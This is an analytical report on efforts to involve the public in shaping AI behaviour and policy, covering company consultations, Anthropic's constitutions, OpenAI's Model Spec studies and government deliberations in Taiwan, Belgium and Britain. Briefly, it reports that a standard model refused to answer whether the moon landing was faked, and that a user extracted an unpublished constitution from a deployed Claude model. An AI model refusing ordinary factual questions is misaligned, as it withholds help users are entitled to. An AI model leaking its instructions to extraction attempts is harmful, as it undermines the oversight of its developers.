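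These were the models' default answers. An agent that has interviewed a religious user has more information about that person's views, but its answers can still resemble the default. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where agents join debates for their users. Within each debate, opinions that agents wrote from their general notes on a user had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without such an interview began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

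Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, so collecting more information about each user may not solve the problem.

### Several models, published records and human approval

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants AI companies to run a global consultation on AI, but she worries that models would compress the world's moral diversity. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes having several models debate, which could leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. Human assemblies could then ratify, amend or replace the result.

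Using several models may add less variety than one would expect, since all 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study leaned the same way. On Habermolt, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar (0.747) as those of the site's own agents. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" worked better in Zhang and colleagues' study, raising the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. An organiser could draft more varied statements this way, but people would still have to say which ones they agreed with.

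A published record helps only if somebody reads it. Weinberg wants organisers to show participants how the AI categorised their comments and let them report mistakes. Habermolt lets users correct whatever their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or may never have checked it. A correction only affects what the agent writes in future, so users have to find and fix its past opinions one by one.

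Requiring a person's approval before a contribution counts is safer. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026, collects policy ideas through a chatbot. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, the party receives the AI's summary of a conversation only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. This is practical for a short summary, but approving every argument in a long debate would use up much of the time an AI agent was supposed to save.

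A human assembly asked to approve an AI's summary could catch errors that individuals miss, such as a summary that represents each person's views acceptably but hides a disagreement between them. Members would need the original comments as well as the AI's draft, because they can't restore an objection they haven't seen.

### When an agent adds a voice

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should help citizens deliberate without taking over their judgement, because people have to take part themselves to change their minds and learn to understand each other. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives this some support. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent debated for them. The difference is small, but the direct discussion included no other humans who might also have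 changed their minds.

This is a good argument against sending an agent in place of someone who would have come, but a weaker one against sending an agent for someone who would otherwise go unheard. Most people invited to a citizens' assembly never take part. A nurse who works nights and can't give up several weekends loses nothing if an agent interviews her about 911 calls, shows her what it plans to argue and puts her case to the assembly. Her agent adds her views to the discussion, provided that the members still make the decision and nobody counts her as having deliberated.

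Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents where a discussion depends on a company's or government's confidential information. People could have some influence on decisions that now exclude them. But they couldn't check whether their agents had used the information well, and the organisation that held it would probably run the agents too.

An agent replaces a person's voice when organisers give it a seat that a person would have taken. Snohomish County offered payment and childcare, which made it easier for people with little money or time to attend its assembly. If a county cut that support because agents were cheaper, the nurse's agent would still take part, but other people like her who could have come in person might also be left with only an agent in the discussion.

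## What happened when AI companies asked the public how models should behave?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how AI should behave. There is usually much less evidence that the answers changed a released model than there is about what people said.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. As part of this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public's rules to see how it would differ from one trained on Anthropic's own.

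The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also excluded the people who knew least about AI, those who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

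Participants cast about 34 votes each and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers started them off with 21 examples, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. It took five steps to get from the votes to a trained model:

1. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
2. They kept those with the highest group-aware consensus, up to 95 distinct ideas.
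3. They merged statements that said nearly the same thing, so that no idea would count twice.
4. They reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. During training, a model used these instructions to judge which of two answers was better.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and making answers accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often listed things to avoid. There was little open conflict among voters. On the median statement, the shares of votes for and against were 75 percentage points apart.

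The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. To test helpfulness and harmlessness, they paid raters to chat with two models at once and choose the answer they preferred, with 500 comparisons per pair. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and set the score of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Instant 1.2 at zero.

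| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were about equally capable and equally helpful. The 22-point gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and means the higher-scoring model would win about 53 percent of comparisons. It is unclear which model the gap favours, because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table. Huang and colleagues conclude that users would not find much difference between the models.

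The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test that gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. For instance, a question might mention a young man and an old man and ask which of them struggled with his phone. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability.

Landemore cites this as evidence that public input can improve a model. It is some evidence, but the improvement may have come more from the content of the rules than from who wrote them. Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing a constitution that stressed impartiality and disability, but nobody trained a model on one to check. The public model also more often declined to give political opinions, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans at every point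 on the political spectrum. The same reluctance may have helped it on the bias test, where the right response to an ambiguous question is not to guess.

The public model was more willing to state facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the models to settle conflicts between principles, although they say such tradeoffs need much more human input. None of their tests was designed to measure catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or resisting human control. The experiment shows that ordinary people's rules can produce a chatbot about as useful and inoffensive as one trained on the company's rules, but it provides very little evidence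 about whether those rules would keep a much more powerful model safe.

Anthropic did not turn the public model into a product, but one idea from the project reached a released model. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic credits the research for a new principle in Claude's constitution that encourages respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

In 2023 OpenAI started Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant programme to find ways a company could consult the public about AI. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, and each team built a prototype of a consultation method. The programme did not produce a set of public demands that OpenAI could accept or reject.

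Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". She designs citizens' assemblies and wants companies to hold more of them, so her standard is high, but she also saw the programme from inside. OpenAI continued to consult people on a small scale. By February 2025, it had run pilots with about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes to its model specification, the Model Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI, 2025).

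Meta did more to get people talking to each other. Its first Community Forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Forums on generative AI followed in October 2023 and October 2024. Participants considered how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep people's data. By 2024 the subject had widened to AI agents, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Landemore puts attendance at more than 1,000 for each of these two forums, while Tech Policy Press gives a combined total of 1,500 for two forums on chatbots and agents.

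Meta ran both forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses deliberative polling. The lab reported on the 2023 forum in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). A recurring result was that people accepted many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept them properly informed.

It is hard to trace a change in any Meta model to these forums. Before the 2023 results came out, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but added that the company was still working out how to use such input in its systems. Meta was promising to look for a way to use the results, and people outside the company can't easily check whether it did.

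In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere took part in a joint forum with a representative sample of 503 people from India and the United States. The announcement, Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, describes the forum as putting ordinary people at the centre of decisions about AI agents. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were more modest: how people should use agents, and where users see the most value in them. A company might equally ask the second question in market research. Sharing a forum could spread good practice across an industry, but it also makes it easier for each company to leave the others to respond to the results.

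### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's consultation has a much clearer record. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), the company set out to learn how people wanted its models to behave on sensitive subjects and where their views differed from the Model Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and others were in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

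OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. Each request came with four possible replies. OpenAI had generated three to reflect different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, ranked the four replies, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own.

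To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker by instructing GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to rank the same four replies by how well they followed the document. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

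### Why 80 percent agreement is not 80 percent approval

Nobody was asked whether they approve of OpenAI's rules, so the figure does not mean that 80 percent of people do. People can prefer the same reply as the ranker without accepting the rule behind it. For example, someone might favour a cautious answer about medicine because it is polite, while under the Model Spec it is better because it admits uncertainty.

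A ranking also shows only which replies people prefer to others. A participant who disliked all four still had to rank one first.

The number also needs a baseline. If agreement is counted pair by pair, as in a later OpenAI study, a random ranking of four replies would agree on half of the six pairs on average. Suppose the ranker's order is A, B, C, D and a participant's is B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 percent, but disagree about which reply the chatbot should give.

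The average also depends on which requests OpenAI selected. If people agreed with the ranker 90 percent of the time on honesty and 70 percent on sexual content, the average would be 80 percent in a study with equal numbers of each kind of request. It would be 75 percent if three quarters of the requests were about sexual content, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

Finally, the ranker's rankings reflect more than the Model Spec. The document leaves a lot open, and OpenAI acknowledges that different models would interpret it differently. The ranker's training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings too, so it might have agreed with participants fairly often even without the document. OpenAI could test this by giving the same model no specification, or a deliberately bad one, and measuring how far agreement fell.

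### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher could see things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

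The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one adopted change and describes two proposals OpenAI did not adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule, and the ban on manipulative targeting stayed |
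| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | It could help people target voters individually on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and product work on safeguards |

The adopted change was small. The old text already allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text clarified that this applied to every political subject. OpenAI overrode or postponed what many participants wanted on the two proposals that would have let the models do substantially more. This fits its stated approach, in which changes to higher-authority rules are less likely to succeed.

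OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Someone ranking replies to a single request may find one persuasive message harmless without seeing what happens when a campaign sends a different message to each of ten million voters. Similarly, participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

But OpenAI designed the task this way. A citizens' assembly could have heard from specialists in election manipulation and child protection before voting, and might then have agreed with the company or proposed a compromise the company had not considered. The refusals therefore show a weakness in asking people for quick rankings, and are poor evidence that the public can't handle such tradeoffs.

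OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Someone who ranked an explicit story first may have wanted fewer restrictions, or may have just thought it was the best written of the four. OpenAI could have settled this by showing participants the proposed wording, with examples of how a model would behave under it, and asking whether they agreed.

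OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Model Spec. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the text and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The August study did not test a released model before and after the changes, so it shows an effect on the rules but not on ChatGPT users' experience.

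### CoVal and the reasons behind a ranking

In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers returned to the criteria that participants had scored and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that rankings do not show why someone preferred a reply. People who prefer the longer of two answers may want more detail, or they may prefer it because it happens to be kinder.

For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. Positive ratings marked what a reply should do and negative ratings what it should avoid, with numbers further from zero showing that the person cared more. Participants could also add and rate their own criteria. After language models helped remove unusable entries, the dataset contained 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

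The criteria show some disagreements. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, some people wanted arguments on both sides so that users could decide for themselves. One criterion was to take a clear, one-sided stance, but its average rating was negative. On the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to explain the relevant Islamic context.

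Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of CoVal. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per request. The shorter version is easier to apply, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

The scoring formula also affects how much each person's opinion counts. In CoVal-full, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could not see the criteria that others added, so each added criterion has only its author's rating. The formula gives unusual concerns a chance to register, but it can also give one person's strong opinion as much weight as the milder opinion of 16 people. A criterion that its author rated 10 has a weight of 10, the same as one that 16 people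 rated 5 on average (5 × 2, because the fourth root of 16 is 2).

To check whether the criteria predicted what people wanted, the researchers ran a new study with 982 participants. Of these, 685 had taken part before, and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. They ranked three replies to each request: the favourite from the original study, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. The test covered 140 requests.

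Individual participants preferred the reply with the higher CoVal score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching it on about 75 percent of pairs. This is expected when people disagree, since a score that fits the average can't fit everyone. Small differences in score meant little, but large ones predicted preferences more reliably.

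The researchers also scored five models from the GPT-5 family, and all scored well above 50 percent. On CoVal-core, this means they generally satisfied at least two of the four criteria. Models that reason before answering scored higher than their chat counterparts. An internal model that complied more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest, so participants did not simply want a chatbot that does whatever users ask.

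Some of the scores look doubtful. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria was that the reply should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat received the point, although its printed reply leaves a blank for the family's own belief and never says this. Many religious parents would also reject the criterion itself. Publishing the criteria and replies lets outsiders notice both problems, which they couldn't do from a ranking alone.

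Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research, and stress that the criteria belong to the participants, not OpenAI. They do not report that OpenAI used it to train or change a released model. They also warn against treating the score as a target, because a model could learn to write long answers to satisfy every criterion.

### Anthropic's interviews with its users

Anthropic ran a far larger and more open-ended exercise in December 2025. For one week it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

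A version of Claude conducted the interviews. It asked everyone a fixed set of questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude also sorted the interviews into categories and picked out representative quotations. Researchers at Anthropic analysed the results and reviewed the quotations before publication.

The largest group, 18.8 percent, mainly wanted help to do better work. Many people first mentioned productivity, then talked about time with their families when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. When asked about progress, 81 percent said AI had at some point taken a step towards what they hoped for. The most common worries were unreliable answers (26.7 percent), jobs and the economy (22.3 percent), and losing human autonomy (21.9 percent). Only 6.7 percent raised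 the danger of AI escaping human control or threatening humanity's survival.

The participants were Claude users who chose to talk to it about AI, so the percentages don't represent the public. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have encouraged positive answers. The same model conducted and classified the interviews, so its misunderstandings could affect both steps, including how it interpreted complaints about Claude itself.

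The interviews describe people's experiences in detail but offer little guidance on how a model should behave. For example, 11.7 percent of interviewees worried that AI was too restricted, while 10.8 percent worried that it was too permissive or agreeable. Anthropic could therefore cite the interviews to justify either loosening or tightening Claude's rules. To choose between the two, it would have to ask people about particular cases, as OpenAI did.

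Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It lists some effects on its research, including a follow-up study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time and plans to look further into economic harm. It does not name any rule or behaviour that it changed as a result.

### Who wrote Claude's 2026 constitution

On January 21, 2026, about two months before it published the interview results, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude. It sets out what values and priorities the model should have, and the people who decided this were mostly Anthropic's own staff. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, and lists Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many others as contributors.

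Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback on the draft. Anthropic says it will probably also consult experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. The acknowledgements name 15 external reviewers. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that two of them are Catholic clergy: a parish priest with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and a bishop with a background in moral theology.

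Anthropic did not consult a representative sample or hold a public vote. Landemore criticises the company for this because it had already shown in 2023 that it could train a model on rules from ordinary people. She wants it to open the next revision to the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

Anthropic could reply that the new constitution is much harder to write by vote. The previous one was a list of separate principles, so a popular statement from Polis could go straight into it. The new one has more than 35,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and explains the reasons for its rules so that Claude can apply them in unfamiliar situations. A sentence added to it may contradict something ten pages earlier. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* web page also says the text is written mainly for Claude and is "optimized for precision over accessibility", which makes it harder for most people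 to comment on.

This is a good argument against letting a thousand people draft the whole text, but a much weaker one against asking them about the main choices in it. For instance, Anthropic says Claude should generally put human oversight of AI ahead of its broader ethical judgement when the two conflict, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values and people need to be able to correct them. An assembly could hear the case for and against this priority in an afternoon, and Anthropic could then write the assembly's conclusion into the text.

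Unlike the other exercises, this one shaped released models directly. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, and Claude uses it to produce training material for later models, such as example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Willison describes how a user extracted an earlier version from Claude Opus 4.5, a publicly available model, late in 2025, before Anthropic had published the constitution. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used that version in training.

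### What the companies have done since

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it changes the Model Spec. Anyone who works at OpenAI can comment or propose a change, and a group of staff from research, product, safety, legal and other teams approves the final version. People outside the company can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but they have no vote on approval. OpenAI also says it continues to invest in collective alignment. Because the Model Spec is public, critics can tell whether a model's bad answer is a mistake or the intended behaviour.

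Anthropic has widened its contacts with religious leaders. According to a news report quoted on Currier's blog, the company plans to go beyond Catholic institutions to other faiths. Such leaders can bring moral traditions that software engineers may know little about. But a company that picks its advisers can avoid the ones most likely to object, and members of a religion often disagree with their clergy.

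Anthropic has also started to survey people who do not use its products. In June, it published the first results of a series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), from a weighted online sample of 51,993 Americans questioned in November and December 2025. Of these, 64 percent worried about job loss, while 22.3 percent of interviewed Claude users brought up jobs or the economy. Part of the gap arises because the survey offered a list of 20 possible harms to choose from, while the interviewer asked an open question. Some of it may also reflect who took part, since 54 percent of surveyed Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who never did.

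Only 15 percent of those surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. Anthropic responded that companies should not set the direction of AI alone, and pointed to its proposals for mandatory safety testing and for government power to block or recall dangerous systems. The published results cover hopes, fears, work and regulation, but include no question about what Claude's constitution should contain or who should approve the next one.

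## What have governments tried, and what do people ask for?

Public input could achieve much more through governments than through companies, because a government can write what people ask for into a law that every company has to follow, while a company can change only its own models. But it is hard to show that a public process on AI has changed a law, since officials can present a bill already under way as what people asked for.

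### Taiwan's deliberation on false information

On March 23, 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon in online groups of about ten, discussing how large internet platforms should use AI against false information. The government's digital ministry commissioned a Taiwanese university to run the event with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The event used deliberative polling, as Meta's Community Forums did. Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, later described it as a response to deepfake scam advertisements, which Taiwan could not simply censor.

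The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and got 1,760 usable replies, just under 1 percent. They chose participants from these to match the population on gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. Tang has called the group "statistically the same as the wider polity". But 88 percent of participants had a college or graduate degree, according to *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. People who need a computer or the internet for work made up 93 percent of participants, compared with the organisers' target of about 54 percent.

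The briefing material was two short videos and a handbook with arguments for and against the organisers' proposals. Each group chose two questions for a panel of eight experts. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 people stayed throughout and completed the questionnaire before and after the discussion.

The groups' questions to the experts were often sharper than the proposals. Participants asked how Taiwan would collect fines from foreign companies, and whether a fine would exceed the profit from breaking the rule. They also asked how a government could judge whether AI-generated content was true without suppressing free speech.

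### How opinions changed in an afternoon

Comparing the two questionnaires shows whether discussing the subject changed people's answers. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as agreement.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
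| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until they are corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
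| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |

Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals the ministry lists and rose for two. Most of the falls were small, and with 436 people a change of two or three points could easily be chance. All but one proposal still had the support of at least three quarters of participants at the end.

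The exception is the disclosure of algorithms, which lost a third of its supporters. The ministry does not explain why. Participants may have heard that scammers could study a published detection method to get round it, or realised that they wouldn't understand the algorithm anyway. Some may have moved only from mild support to the neutral midpoint, so the drop doesn't mean that 27 percent of participants turned against disclosure. But a government relying on the first questionnaire would have thought it had overwhelming support for a rule that only a small majority favoured after an afternoon's discussion.

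The number of people who saw AI as having a positive effect on daily life also rose, as did the number who saw a negative one. These changes are compatible, because someone who learns how AI can both create and detect fake videos has a reason to see both effects. Participants' average number of correct answers to factual questions also rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.0.

The ministry describes no control group that answered both questionnaires without deliberating. Such a group would have shown how much answers change anyway, for instance because people have seen the questions before. That effect is unlikely to explain why support for one proposal fell 27 points while support for most of the others hardly changed, so the discussion or the briefing probably contributed. It is less clear that deliberation caused the smaller changes. For example, trust in the ministry rose from 59 to 68 percent,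 which may partly reflect participants' gratitude to it for hosting them.

The questionnaire also did not settle the first topic, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* presents as a choice between stronger self-regulation by platforms and stronger government supervision. Participants rated the two separately, and 85.3 percent agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility while 86.2 percent agreed that government should. Since these add up to 171.5 percent, at least 71.5 percent of participants must have agreed with both, and either a company lobbyist or a regulator could quote the result as a mandate.

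### Did the deliberation change Taiwan's law?

On April 17, less than four weeks later, the ministry discussed the results with large international technology companies. The companies were positive about letting Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre test their language models, and described tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content that they already had or were about to introduce. The ministry doesn't report any commitments that the companies made because of the deliberation.

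The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law, which required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of real people. The legislature passed the law on July 12, 2024 (Tseng and Yang, *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*), and it took effect at the end of that month. It covers Google, YouTube, Line, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These platforms must remove or block an advertisement within 24 hours after the authorities notify them that it is fraudulent (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms*, 2024).

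Some of the law addresses questions participants had asked. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that a foreign platform without an office in Taiwan must appoint a local representative, which makes penalties easier to enforce. Fines range from about $6,900 to $345,000 and can be repeated until the platform complies. In serious cases, the government can restrict traffic to the site.

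The first fine came in May 2025, when Meta had to pay about $34,000 for failing to disclose who had placed and paid for two Facebook advertisements. This is trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the participants who worried that fines would be smaller than the profits had a reasonable concern. However, the government imposes fines per advertisement, so a platform that ran thousands without labels could owe much more.

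None of this shows that the deliberation caused the law. The ministry says that the results correspond to the draft, and fraud was already a large enough problem in Taiwan for a government to act without consulting the public. The law is also much narrower than what participants supported. It regulates advertisements, but 88 percent of participants wanted platforms to detect and label AI-generated content in ordinary posts too. The deliberation may have helped by showing legislators that tougher rules for platforms would be popular. Showing more than that would require a draft from before March 23 and a clause that changed afterwards.

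### A Belgian panel that reported after the vote

Belgium's panel on AI had more time but less effect on legislation. Belgium ran it while holding the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU law, in the first half of 2024. Belgium invited 16,000 people and selected 60 by lot, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). They met over three weekends, starting in late February, and wrote nine key messages.

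Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the panel's first message, on work, was that AI must assist people and not replace them. The panel also wanted an ambitious European strategy for AI, with more investment. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the messages as a general direction rather than specific measures, which makes it almost impossible to check whether anyone followed them. For example, a government that subsidised AI in hospitals and one that banned AI from replacing nurses could both claim to have followed the first message.

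The panel did raise specific concerns, about AI's environmental effects and deepfakes. Press Club Brussels reports that its members did not find these sufficiently reflected in EU policy, including the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But the panel presented its results on May 25, 2024, four days after the Council gave the AI Act its final approval. Belgium's government, which had convened the panel, held the Council presidency for only five more weeks.

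Maarten Demarsin, who helped organise the panel, told Democracy Technologies that it was not meant to replace legislators, and most citizens' assemblies only offer guidance. That is a good answer to critics who fear that assemblies take power from elected politicians, but it doesn't explain why the guidance on Europe's first comprehensive AI law came too late to influence the text. If the panel had met a year earlier, negotiators could at least have responded openly to its concerns about deepfakes, even if they rejected them.

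### A summit and a classroom in Britain

When the British government held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI alongside it. Over four days, members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance followed the summit's webcasts, went to fringe events and questioned experts who had taken part. They then wrote recommendations. Davies (2026) credits the panel with adding depth to the summit's discussions in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but does not name any decision it changed.

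In 2025, the Department for Education commissioned a dialogue about generative AI in schools. Teachers received a toolkit for running discussions with their pupils, including those with additional educational needs. In six weeks the project gathered views from more than 1,000 students, who stressed that AI should not weaken their relationships with teachers. Davies writes that the dialogue led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools.

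Davies works for Connected by Data, which ran the project, and does not identify the changes, so this is weaker evidence than a marked-up draft would be. The students also cannot be taken to represent all British pupils, because their teachers chose to take part. But Davies's claim is plausible because the department that asked the question also wrote the standards. The People's Panel, by contrast, had to persuade governments and companies at a summit, none of which had asked for its advice.

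### The campaign for a Citizens' Track

Citizens are even further from the decision in international negotiations. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", as quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). People who belonged to neither a delegation nor an organisation had no place in it.

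The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to change this. Its supporters include Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) expected the assembly to take up AI in early 2026. On the day the Dialogue opened, the campaign published a white paper. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies and three colleagues, proposes that communities hold their own assemblies on AI and that international bodies create "docking points" to receive the results.

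A docking point is a fixed place in an official process where the conclusions of a public deliberation must be considered. For example, assemblies could send in their priorities before diplomats settle the agenda, or present their findings in the main programme. The campaign also wants a standing body to track how this input shaped the discussions and report back to the people who took part. This body matters most for accountability, because without it delegates could listen to an assembly and then ignore it without consequence.

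Davies had asked for less for the first Dialogue. The requests to the UN included space to exhibit the results of earlier public dialogues, and live video links so that members of community assemblies could question experts in Geneva. The campaign got an official side event, a breakfast roundtable, and it exhibited at a neighbouring AI summit. The exhibition featured the PAVE Case Book, a new collection of case studies. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the book as covering more than 80 participatory processes on AI in the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries.

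These totals count participants rather than decisions, so they show only that a great many people are willing to discuss AI. The white paper goes further, claiming that public participation cuts through "geopolitical and corporate gridlock". The Taiwanese and Belgian exercises can't support this, since neither had to get rival governments to agree. They do support the white paper's more modest claim that ordinary people can cope with a technical subject.

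### What came out of Geneva

The Dialogue's official summary did not include a citizens' track among its main conclusions. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw governments and others converging. The area closest to the campaign's aims is a call for stronger international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement". The UN mostly uses "stakeholders" to mean organisations, such as companies, universities and charities, so it is not clear that the term covers an assembly of 40 residents.

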